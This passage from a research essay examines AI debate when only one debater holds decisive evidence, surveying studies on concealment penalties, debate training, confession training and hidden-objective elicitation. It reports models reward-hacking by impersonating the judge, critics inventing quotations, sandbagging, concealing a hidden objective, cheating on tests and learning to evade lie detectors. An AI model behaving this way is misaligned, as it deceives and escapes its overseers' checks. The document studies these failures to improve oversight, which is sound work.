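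Chiesa and colleagues get around their own result by having the outside source sign each answer together with the question. In the table problem, the judge itself has to look up the row because it can't otherwise tell whether A is inventing the entries. With signatures, the judge can verify an answer without asking the question again.

Suppose the carmaker wants to keep its braking software secret, and an independent laboratory runs the 1,000 tests. For each test, the laboratory signs a statement naming the software version, the test and the result. To convince the judge without revealing the software, A gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has software and a full set of laboratory statements, that every signature is valid, and that every result is a pass. If test 612 failed, A has no signed pass for it and can't complete the proof without forging a signature.

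In the basic version, a false claim has up to about a 75% chance of passing a single run of the proof. This limit falls to about 0.02% after 30 runs. Opening a few logs could never establish that no test failed, but the judge can quickly check a proof of that claim because the judge's work grows very slowly with the length of the computation.

The method requires an honest signer, though not an honest opponent. The signer sees the questions, which may contain the secret. It must sign only genuine answers and protect its signing key. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that the signer could be a doctor, a laboratory or secure hardware. A party outside the debate must therefore vouch for the facts, much as a witness does under oath. The signature makes it easy to check that the signer made the statement, but it doesn't make the signer more honest.

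The construction also assumes that each question has one fixed answer, but real test results can vary from run to run. If the software passes a test 30% of the time and the laboratory signs every attempt separately, A has a 97% chance of getting at least one signed pass in ten attempts. The laboratory could prevent this by numbering the attempts, provided the proof must account for all of them.

Somebody has to specify the check in advance, which is easy for "all 1,000 tests passed" and much harder for "these were the right tests to run". B would still be useful for arguing about the second claim.

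### How courts protect secrets

Courts deal with the same conflict between secrecy and verification by deciding who may see the evidence.

| Arrangement | Who sees the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The holder and its lawyers | Nobody else can check the evidence |
| Protective order | Approved people on the other side | They may leak it |
| Private inspection | The court | The court may miss what an expert opponent would notice |
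| Signed answers | The holder, and the signer if the questions reveal it | The signer may be dishonest or careless |

A protective order still lets an opponent search the evidence, but a court can't make an expert forget a rival's source code. Developers have more control over an AI debater. They can run debater B on an isolated machine, give it debater A's files and delete that copy of B afterwards.

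B could still leak the secret in its arguments to the judge. Developers could limit B's replies to log numbers and a few fixed phrases, but then B could not explain a subtle flaw. The arrangement works best when the judge may see the secret but the public may not, as when a company's own staff judge the debate.

### Accurate statements that steer the judge

Even if every page is genuine, a debater can influence the judge by choosing which pages to show. Holland and colleagues study a debater that wins honestly while pursuing a second aim. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove the bridge is unsafe using mostly evidence that points to poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict from accurate statements, but also forms a belief about the cause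 of the damage, which nobody debated.

In their mathematical model, where copies can be questioned, a debater can lean slightly in one direction each round. Each lean is too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but over many rounds the judge can learn a good deal from them about the second question. So even when the verdict is correct, the debate may have affected the judge in other ways. The harm depends on what the judge does next. It is small if the judge only has to close the bridge, but large if the same judge then decides who pays for the repairs.

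Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent lean across recent rounds, even if no single statement is inaccurate enough to challenge. Looking at more rounds exposes smaller leans but gives the judge more work. Their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and does not ensure that a debate reveals nothing beyond its verdict.

### Could a debater have a duty of completeness?

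The completeness rule in court helps a party only if it knows what its opponent left out, so a debate would need to place the duty on A.

A duty to "reveal everything relevant" would be too vague to enforce because A would decide what was relevant. It might also give the judge more than it could read. Under a narrower rule, whenever A relies on one item from a set, it would have to give B the whole set. If A cites one passing log from a set of 1,000, B gets all 1,000. A program could enforce this by comparing the possession log with the files A released, and the judge would read only the pages B picked out. Developers would have to define the sets in advance. Otherwise, A could describe its 999 passing logs as a separate set and withhold the remaining one.

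Some evidence that would hurt A's case, such as an email in which an engineer doubts the test method, doesn't belong to any obvious set. The rule could cover such evidence by requiring A to disclose anything it holds that might change the verdict. But A would then decide whether the evidence matters while having a reason to hide it, as prosecutors do.

An independent auditor, human or AI, could check A's decisions by reviewing some debates afterwards, if it had access to everything in the possession log. If it reviewed 5% of debates and caught 80% of the omissions in them, it would catch 4% of omissions overall. If concealment wins half the time, a penalty worth more than 12.5 wins would deter it, compared with 50 wins at a detection rate of 1%. An AI auditor built from the same model as A might overlook the same things, and any auditor would have to see A's secrets.

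Rules about which evidence debaters may show can also cause omissions. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters could reveal only those pixels of an image that contained part of a handwritten digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why dishonest debaters found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8.

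None of these duties would control emphasis. In the bridge debate, A could hand over every inspection report and still spend all its turns on the ones about maintenance. B would see this, but a debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to object to a slant that doesn't affect the verdict. The check proposed by Holland and colleagues would give B a reason to object, because a successful challenge wins the debate. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that the judge could punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. As with allegations of concealment, the judge would have to demand specifics from B.

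## Experiments with AI debaters and judges who cannot see the evidence

Most experiments on AI debate hide the evidence from the judge but give it to both debaters. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about judges who lack the evidence, but much less about a debater who alone has access to evidence such as test logs.

### From pixels to short stories

The 2018 paper that proposed AI debate included a first test. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels.

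Much of that gain depended on making the liar name its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. Without this commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. If the liar has committed to calling a 4 a 9, the honest debater can pick pixels that tell those two digits apart. Without the commitment, it has to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same few pixels.

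Later experiments used short stories. Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue over hard comprehension questions about science fiction that the judge had not read. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, yet judges picked the right answer 84% of the time. For comparison, they were right in 74% of consultancies, in which one adviser who has read the story argues for a single answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

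When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, they caught it 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. The debater model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive one. The judge read three rounds of argument.

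| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story itself scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Persuasive skill seems to help the judge find the right answer when an equally informed opponent can reply, but without such an opponent it seems to help the speaker whether or not they are right.

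Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training a small model to win these debates raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain. They also showed the judge two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, where neither consultant had seen the other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage in these tests may therefore come from two opposed readers each picking quotations from the same story, and less from their replies to each other. If only one debater has the story, the judge does not get a second set of quotations.

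### What checked quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues used software to check each quotation word for word against the story, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They acknowledge that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

They also ran the debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone and with both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone. Surprisingly, it was most accurate with quotations alone, which implies that the arguments helped the liar more than the honest debater. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said that they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

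Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, take this as a reason for caution. If most of the benefit came from the quotation checker, the experiments provide less support for debate itself, and people who oversee very capable AI systems may have no such checker. Their own study used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks. On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with either consultancy or an unaided guess. But all the judges did best when they could read the article.

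That last result favours disclosing the evidence to the judge over having debaters argue about evidence the judge can't see, at least when the evidence is short enough to read. It doesn't settle what to do when there is too much for the judge to read, such as a million pages of documents.

Giving both debaters the text doesn't guarantee they will use it well, either. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were human, found the same fault in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong. The Texas defence lawyers who never opened the prosecution's files also failed to use evidence that was available to them.

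### How much depends on the judge

Debate looks good when the evidence is hidden from the judge because the debaters can obviously help by supplying it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

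*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether a weak judge's verdicts could serve as rewards for training a stronger model. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether the solution was right, and the judge, who could see the problem and the solution, decided. The study scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no real difference in the other two.

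The successful pairings shared two features. The critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one, because it summarised the critic's view instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the first feature suggests a problem with private evidence. Even a very capable critic may be no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution if it cannot see the decisive log.

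Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals. This fits the result with two separate consultants, but both findings are about verdicts on single questions, not about what debaters might learn from rebuttals over many rounds of training.

Two studies from October 2026 tested human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave people debates that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. Neither side had a hidden document. By design, about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged. When panels of people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

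AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Both models began with far more correct answers than the human judges, so there were fewer wrong answers for a debate to correct and more right answers for it to overturn.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much style alone could change verdicts. They used AI-written debates about detective stories that the 369 judges had not read. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both drew on the same facts. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchor. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average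 of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI model in a pretest, so the average attempt at manipulation would probably work less well than these did. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways the judge. Speaking order had a larger effect than the rewrites. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they were close to chance. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having each debater write an opening statement without seeing the other's.

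In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Paying attention to the evidence may have made them more accurate, or careful readers may be more likely both to cite evidence and to judge correctly. If the first explanation is right, a rule that produces more physical evidence would help only judges who pay attention to it.

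### A judge who can check a few facts

A judge who can't read the whole record might still be able to check parts of it. A 2026 blog post describes an experiment on this, with a disappointing result.

The author had a model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and answering it required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both able to read the description, each argued for one of the answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the debate. It could then submit a limited number of factual claims to a fact-checker, another copy of the same model that could read the description. The fact-checker was supposed to reply that the description supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it.

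The experiment used two judges, one the same size as the debaters and one much smaller (Llama 3 8B), and measured how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | Larger judge fooled | Smaller judge fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries, which covers 39. A couple of queries made both judges worse, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

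To find out why, the author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether it was disputed. The fact-checker should have replied that the text did not address the point, but it answered "no", which weakened the honest debater's case. In effect, the fact-checker drew an adverse inference from a meaningless gap in the text.

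About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors came from another kind of failure. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received confirmation that it was true, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. A debater with 999 passing logs could easily exploit this.

The author draws cautious conclusions. The first kind of error looks like a flaw in the fact-checker that a better design might remove, and the larger judge already made fewer errors of the second kind. It is unclear whether the gap in ability between judge and debaters matters, or whether the 8B model is too weak to judge and the 70B model too weak to argue for a subtle falsehood. The smaller judge also ran out of room for text when it asked many questions.

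The low starting error rate is somewhat suspicious too. A judge with no access to the facts was right 98% of the time, so the wrong answers were probably easy to recognise from the arguments, and extra information could lower accuracy by more than it could raise it. The absence of errors at 20 queries also doesn't prove that enough checking solves the problem. If the true error rate were still 5.3%, as with five queries, a run of 39 debates would contain no errors about 12% of the time.

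Even so, the experiment suggests a risk in private inspection and spot checks, because the judge chose what to verify and often chose badly. Letting the debaters choose the queries might work better, but only if the honest debater has read the text and so knows which fact is decisive.

### Hidden from the judge or hidden from the opponent

These experiments differ in who can see the decisive evidence, and only some of the possible arrangements have had a test.

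| Who sees the decisive evidence | What the experiment measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | Whether informed opponents can guide an ignorant judge | Khan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues |
| Both debaters and the judge | Whether argument helps a weaker judge to reason | Elasky and colleagues |
| One adviser, with no opponent | Whether a judge can draw out evidence that the adviser hides | Consultancy in Michael and colleagues |
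| One of two debaters | Whether debate survives private evidence | No published test found |

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also gives the text to both debaters. This design is practical because the experimenter knows the right answer and the judge can't guess it from general knowledge. But both debaters start with the evidence, whereas in court, discovery has to get it to the opponent.

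No published experiment appears to have given the decisive document to only one of two AI debaters, or to have penalized a debater for refusing to answer. Little-noticed work of this kind may exist.

The closest evidence comes from consultancy, in which only the consultant has read the story and, in some versions, the judge can ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that misled human judges, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Typically the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. This is the same problem as debater A's missing log, and it arose even though every verified quotation was genuine.

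Michael and colleagues found the same failure in 52% of their mistaken consultancies. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but they expect it to get harder as the amount of evidence grows and consultants get better at hiding things.

Kenton and colleagues tried a version in which the consultant chose which answer to defend. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so the judge was usually right to agree. But the judge found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. With an informed opponent, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but sometimes rejected a right one.

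Adding an opponent who has not seen the evidence would probably help somewhat. It could notice contradictions, ask sharper questions than a lay judge and point out which passages a candid speaker would have shown, but it could not produce those passages. Judge accuracy with private evidence should therefore fall between the results for consultancy and debate, which were 54% and 76% for Khan and colleagues' AI judge. If most of debate's advantage comes from the second selection of quotations, accuracy is more likely to be near the lower end of that range.

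None of these studies tested a rule about silence. A consultant who ignored a question risked only the judge's suspicion. Michael and colleagues suggest that future judges might announce norms in advance, such as requiring debaters to respond to every claim, but leave the effect of such norms to later work.

### A test with evidence only one debater can see

An experiment to fill the gap could borrow most of its design from these studies. The experimenter would write files for a few hundred fictional products, each with 1,000 test records. In half of the files, every test would pass, and in the other half, one test would fail. Debater A would always argue that no test failed, and debater B would always argue that one did. Five versions of the debate would differ only in what B can obtain and what happens if A refuses.

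| Version | What B can obtain | If A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | All the records | A cannot refuse |
| Private evidence | Only what A chooses to show | Nothing happens |
| Requests | Any record that B asks for, unless A refuses | The judge learns of the refusal |
| Requests with an adverse inference | The same | The judge must presume that the record shows a failure |
| Requests with a penalty | The same | A loses part of its score |

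B needs some basis for its requests, such as an index that lists the date and conditions of each test but not the result. The experimenter should delete some records at random, and tell the judge how often, so that honest debaters sometimes have nothing to produce. Otherwise every failure to produce a record would come from concealment or stubbornness, and the experiment's design would guarantee that the harshest rule looked best.

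The first comparison, between shared and private evidence, would show how much accuracy the judge loses when the opponent can't see the records. Nobody has measured this. The other versions would show how much of that loss each rule recovers. For example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 60% with private evidence but rose to 75% with requests, the requests would have recovered three-quarters of the loss.

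The experimenter should report errors separately for the files with and without a failed test, because average accuracy would not show how often each rule condemns a debater who lost a record by accident. Counting how often B alleges concealment when A has produced everything would also be useful.

The study would need about 370 independent verdicts per version to detect a rise in accuracy from 55% to 65%, or roughly 1,850 for all five versions. If each person decided only one case, that would take several times as many judges as either of the October 2026 studies recruited. But Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements by having each person decide many cases. AI judges would cost far less, but human and AI judges differed in the recent studies, which is a good reason to use both.

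The hardest part may be getting A to conceal anything. Khan and colleagues report that their models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, probably because developers had trained them to be honest. A model like that might hand over the failed test under any rule, so even a useless rule would appear to work. The experimenter could instruct A to hide the record, which would test whether the judge and B can cope with concealment. But testing whether a rule makes A *less willing* to conceal requires a debater that has learned from experience what happens when it conceals evidence.

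## Experiments on training AI models to disclose and on penalising concealment

A debater learns the consequences of concealment through its reward, which the developer sets. Courts can threaten fines, prison or the loss of a lawyer's licence, but these affect debater A only if the developer turns them into a lower score. In other ways the developer has more power than a court, because it can record every file A receives, rerun a debate from any point and change the reward afterwards. However, it can penalise concealment only if somebody detects it.

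### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a win is worth 1 to A and a loss is worth 0. A holds log 612, and disclosing it means certain defeat. If A hides the log, the developers detect this with probability $d$, and A then loses the debate and pays an extra penalty $F$. If nobody detects it, A wins with probability $w$. On average, hiding the log earns A

$$(1-d)\,w - dF$$

Disclosing it earns 0, so the penalty deters concealment only if

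$$F > \frac{(1-d)\,w}{d}$$

With a 20% chance of detection and a 50% chance of winning if undetected, $F$ must be more than 2, which is twice the value of a win.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if undetected concealment wins 50% of the time | Penalty needed if it wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 89.1 |

The figure of 49.5 is slightly below the 50 wins calculated earlier because A now also forfeits the debate when caught.

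If $F$ is zero, A does better by concealing at any detection rate below 100%, because it would have lost by disclosing and is no worse off if it is caught and loses the debate. Default judgments have the same weakness against a party whose case is already hopeless.

Large penalties are dangerous when detection produces false alarms. Suppose an honest A would win every debate, but the developers wrongly accuse it of concealment in 2% of them, perhaps because a storage fault lost a log. With a penalty of 49.5, its average score would be slightly below zero, which is worse than losing every debate.

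*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies this problem among AI merchants that can fabricate claims. Customers' complaints miss some fabrications and sometimes target honest merchants. Its rule therefore tolerates the complaints an honest merchant would expect, plus a margin $m$, and lowers a merchant's reputation only for complaints above that level. If complaints follow a share $p_{\text{det}}$ of fabrications and a share $p_{\text{false}}$ of honest sales, a merchant can fabricate this share of its claims without penalty:

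$$\frac{m\,p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}}}$$

With shares of 80% and 5% and a margin of 50%, the allowance is about 3%. An AI merchant told to exploit the allowance couldn't judge it accurately. It fabricated at rates of 47% to 77%, and its reputation collapsed.

Developers could similarly penalise A only if, over many debates, its logs go missing more often than storage failures would explain. A could still conceal a little without being penalised, and a debater that had trained against the rule would probably estimate how much it could conceal more accurately than a merchant that had only read about the rule.

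### Paying the penalty to the opponent

If the developers only subtract $F$ from A's score, exposing concealment reduces the debaters' combined reward. Two copies of a model that maximised their combined reward would then do better if B kept quiet. Adding $F$ to B's score as well removes this incentive, because the combined reward stays constant. But B then gains $F$ whenever it persuades the judge that A hid something, whether or not A did.

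Suppose $F$ is 2 and B expects to lose. A baseless accusation that works 5% of the time earns B 0.15 on average, counting both the win and the penalty. If B loses nothing when an accusation fails, it should make one in every debate. If B must give A the value of a win when an accusation fails, accusing is worthwhile only when it has more than a 25% chance of success. This rule stops the baseless accusations, but it would also stop B from raising a genuine suspicion that it had only a 20% chance of proving. Courts accept a similar trade-off when they charge a party for a failed motion to compel.

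Better evidence would ease this trade-off. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for falsifiable checks, such as a small counterexample, instead of generic disagreement. With a possession log, developers could reward B only for identifying a file that A received and failed to produce.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a study of training a capable model on the reward for winning, where an AI judge supplies the reward. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

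One model played two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. It wrote a solution as Alice, then criticised that solution as Bob. A weaker judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. With Bob, accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

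| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, Alice alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge, Alice and Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three runs without Bob. The stability is more useful, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

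Bob's behaviour is less encouraging, because it suggests that instructing a model to disclose may not be enough. His standard instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues found that he learned the same adversarial habits, including quibbling about the wording of problems, whether he was told to be honest or to argue against Alice. His reward rose whenever the judge rejected her answer, so the instruction to be honest eventually made no difference. An instruction to disclose log 612 would probably fail in the same way if A were rewarded only for winning.

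In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may have kept him from explaining subtle errors. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy collapsed without a limit on Bob's visible output. Even with a limit, he used bold type and capital letters to insist that errors were catastrophic.

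The training penalised excess words and faulty formatting, but not false statements. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. A program could detect those almost every time, so even a small penalty should deter them. Invented arithmetic errors would be harder to catch.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may lie. Developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's honesty matters to them only if it affects that answer's quality. The legal comparison is loose because lawyers owe the court a duty of candour.

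Their argument also depends on everyone seeing Alice's solution. If Bob lies about line 12, the judge can read that line, but neither B nor the judge can check whether A is lying about log 612. A's answer is also the output the developers want to keep. It may be reasonable to tolerate lies from a critic in the mathematics experiment, but that is no reason to tolerate them from the debater that holds the evidence.

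### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI tried removing the conflict between honesty and success instead of increasing the penalty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it did and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore admit it and keep the reward it got by cheating.

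In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might confess honestly even to a judge it can fool. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is the better strategy for the task. The model can easily show how it cheated, so an honest confession earns more than a second trick would if it convinces the judge more than 50% of the time.

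OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The task required sentences of set lengths, and the model learned to write false word counts beside them. The judge became worse at spotting violations in the main answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all the violations.

Confessions may be less reliable about motives. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Barak and colleagues found that results appeared to get worse after training. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment. The researchers also warn that a model may be honest about the problems developers ask about but not mention others. In a debate, A might admit that it left out a log without saying that the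 log recorded a failure, so the developers should ask about both.

### Immunity, leniency and a confession's price

Confession training is like granting a witness immunity and also paying for the testimony. Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the wrongdoing.

The law is usually less generous. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses schemes in which people who report their own harmful acts pay a smaller, certain penalty instead of risking a larger one. If a polluter faces a fine of 10 and a 20% chance of detection, its expected fine is 2. Charging just under 2 to polluters who come forward gives them a reason to report, while leaving pollution almost as costly as before. The authorities also save the expense of finding those polluters.

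Confession training charges nothing, so the original misconduct remains as profitable as it was. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

If developers reversed A's win when it confessed to hiding log 612, A would have a reason to stay silent. With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 2, A's expected reward for staying silent after winning by concealment is 0.4, so a confession would have to earn more than that. But if A could count on that reward, it would do better to hide the log and confess later than to disclose it at the start for 0. Developers would therefore have to reward early disclosure even more than confession.

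Leniency programmes for cartels also reward speed. The first member to confess receives immunity and the others face severe penalties, so each has a reason to confess before the rest. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a similar race among AI agents that may be colluding, with smaller benefits for later or partial disclosures. Such a race would not help if A alone held the logs, because nobody else could confess first. Developers could give the logs to several separate copies of A and reward the first to reveal a failure, although copies of one model might all stay silent.

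Keeping the two rewards separate avoids these problems during training. A could confess after each practice debate without changing its debate score, and the developers would learn how often it concealed evidence. When using the trained model, they could discard the verdict whenever A confessed. They would have to keep these verdicts out of later training, or A would learn that confessing makes it win less often.

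### Admitting what the instructions say to hide

OpenAI found that most failed confessions came from confusion, not an attempt to mislead, so its results are weak evidence about models that deliberately keep secrets. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective alongside its ordinary task and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one test, the model had to book travel for conference visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though the flights cost far more.

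When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. Li and colleagues then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives. After this training the model nearly always admitted to having one, and almost never claimed to have one when it did not. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

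This is unusually close to the problem of private evidence, because the questioner wanted information that only the model had. But the model was told to hide its objective and got no reward for doing so. A debater that had won thousands of debates by hiding evidence might be harder to change.

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, March 2026) describes agents that learn to report covert misconduct while it is happening. For GPT-4.1, this training cut the share of misconduct attempts that succeeded undetected from 56% to 6%. In a debate, a report made before the verdict would be more useful than a confession afterwards.

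### Deterring a party and training a model

Like companies, AI models can sometimes respond to a penalty that they have only read about. *Truthgate* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet model on 60 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly but could cheat on by writing code to fit the particular tests. Adding one sentence, such as "This session is recorded," reduced cheating. When the model still cheated, it admitted doing so if asked.

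A simple instruction not to cheat also reduced cheating, so the notices may have reminded the model of a rule instead of making it expect detection. The study checked whether a notice merely moved the cheating to where the model thought it was unobserved. The results rule out a shift large enough to restore all the original cheating, but the check had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size.

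Reward training works differently, because a model learns from the penalties it actually receives. If developers catch 1% of concealment, a debater that hides evidence 20 times has an 82% chance of never being caught. Each undetected win reinforces concealment, however large the penalty for being caught. More frequent detection with smaller penalties should therefore discourage concealment more reliably than rare, enormous penalties, even if the average penalty is the same.

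The formula for $F$ also treats the detection rate as fixed, but training can change it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that penalising visible signs of misconduct sometimes taught models to hide those signs. Their rewards were 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, so honesty should have earned a higher average reward once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But models that learned from their own attempts during training still lied in most responses when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

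Developers can plant failing logs in A's files, which lets them detect nearly every concealment in those debates. But A might learn to be candid only when a case looks like a test. Barak and colleagues think confession training can avoid this because its judge doesn't need access to the true answer, so developers can use it across all of a model's ordinary training.

If developers reward only success at a task, honesty about failure can vary widely between training runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. Each run started from a version that often admitted its failures. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny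 rounding errors, could move the share of failures admitted from 19% to 85%.

One debater's candour is therefore weak evidence about another's, even if both were trained the same way. A debate that rewards winning should produce less candour than these puzzles did, since the model lost nothing by admitting a failure in the puzzles.

Feng and colleagues made the admissions more consistent by discouraging the model from drifting from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed. In a separate test, they trained models to use a polite phrase. With no rule about when to use it, the models' final usage ranged from never to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A rule that A must open any failing log in its first turn might be similarly easy to learn, but unlike using the polite phrase, following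 it would make A lose the debate.
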